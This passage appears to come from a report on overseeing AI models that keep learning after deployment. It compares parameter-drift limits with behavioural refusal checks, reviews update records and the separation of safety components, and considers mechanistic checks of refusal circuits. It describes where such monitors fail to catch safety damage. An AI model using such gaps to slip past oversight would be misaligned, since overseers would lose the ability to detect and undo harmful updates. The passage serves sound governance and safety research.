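A drift bound can reduce the amount of testing by letting a model keep learning until it has moved a set distance from the version that passed. That distance is hard to choose. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned from a frozen copy's text changed its parameters more than the one that learned from its own text, yet suffered almost none of the damage. A limit on parameter change would therefore have stopped the less damaged model first. A limit based on behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, would track the damage more directly, but would detect only the changes those requests reveal.

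The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes detailed records of each update, continuing access for regulators, and a separation between the parts of a model that learn and the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Records would help an operator find and undo a harmful update. Separation is harder because current models do not keep safety in separate parameters. Even in Wu's memory table, which confined updates to selected rows, different tasks shared some rows and interfered with each other.

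Researchers might eventually check directly whether an update has damaged the internal mechanism behind a refusal. Such a check could find the damage before the model's behaviour changed, and might be quick enough to run after every update. But existing methods mostly describe a fixed model, and researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking a mechanism as the parameters change.
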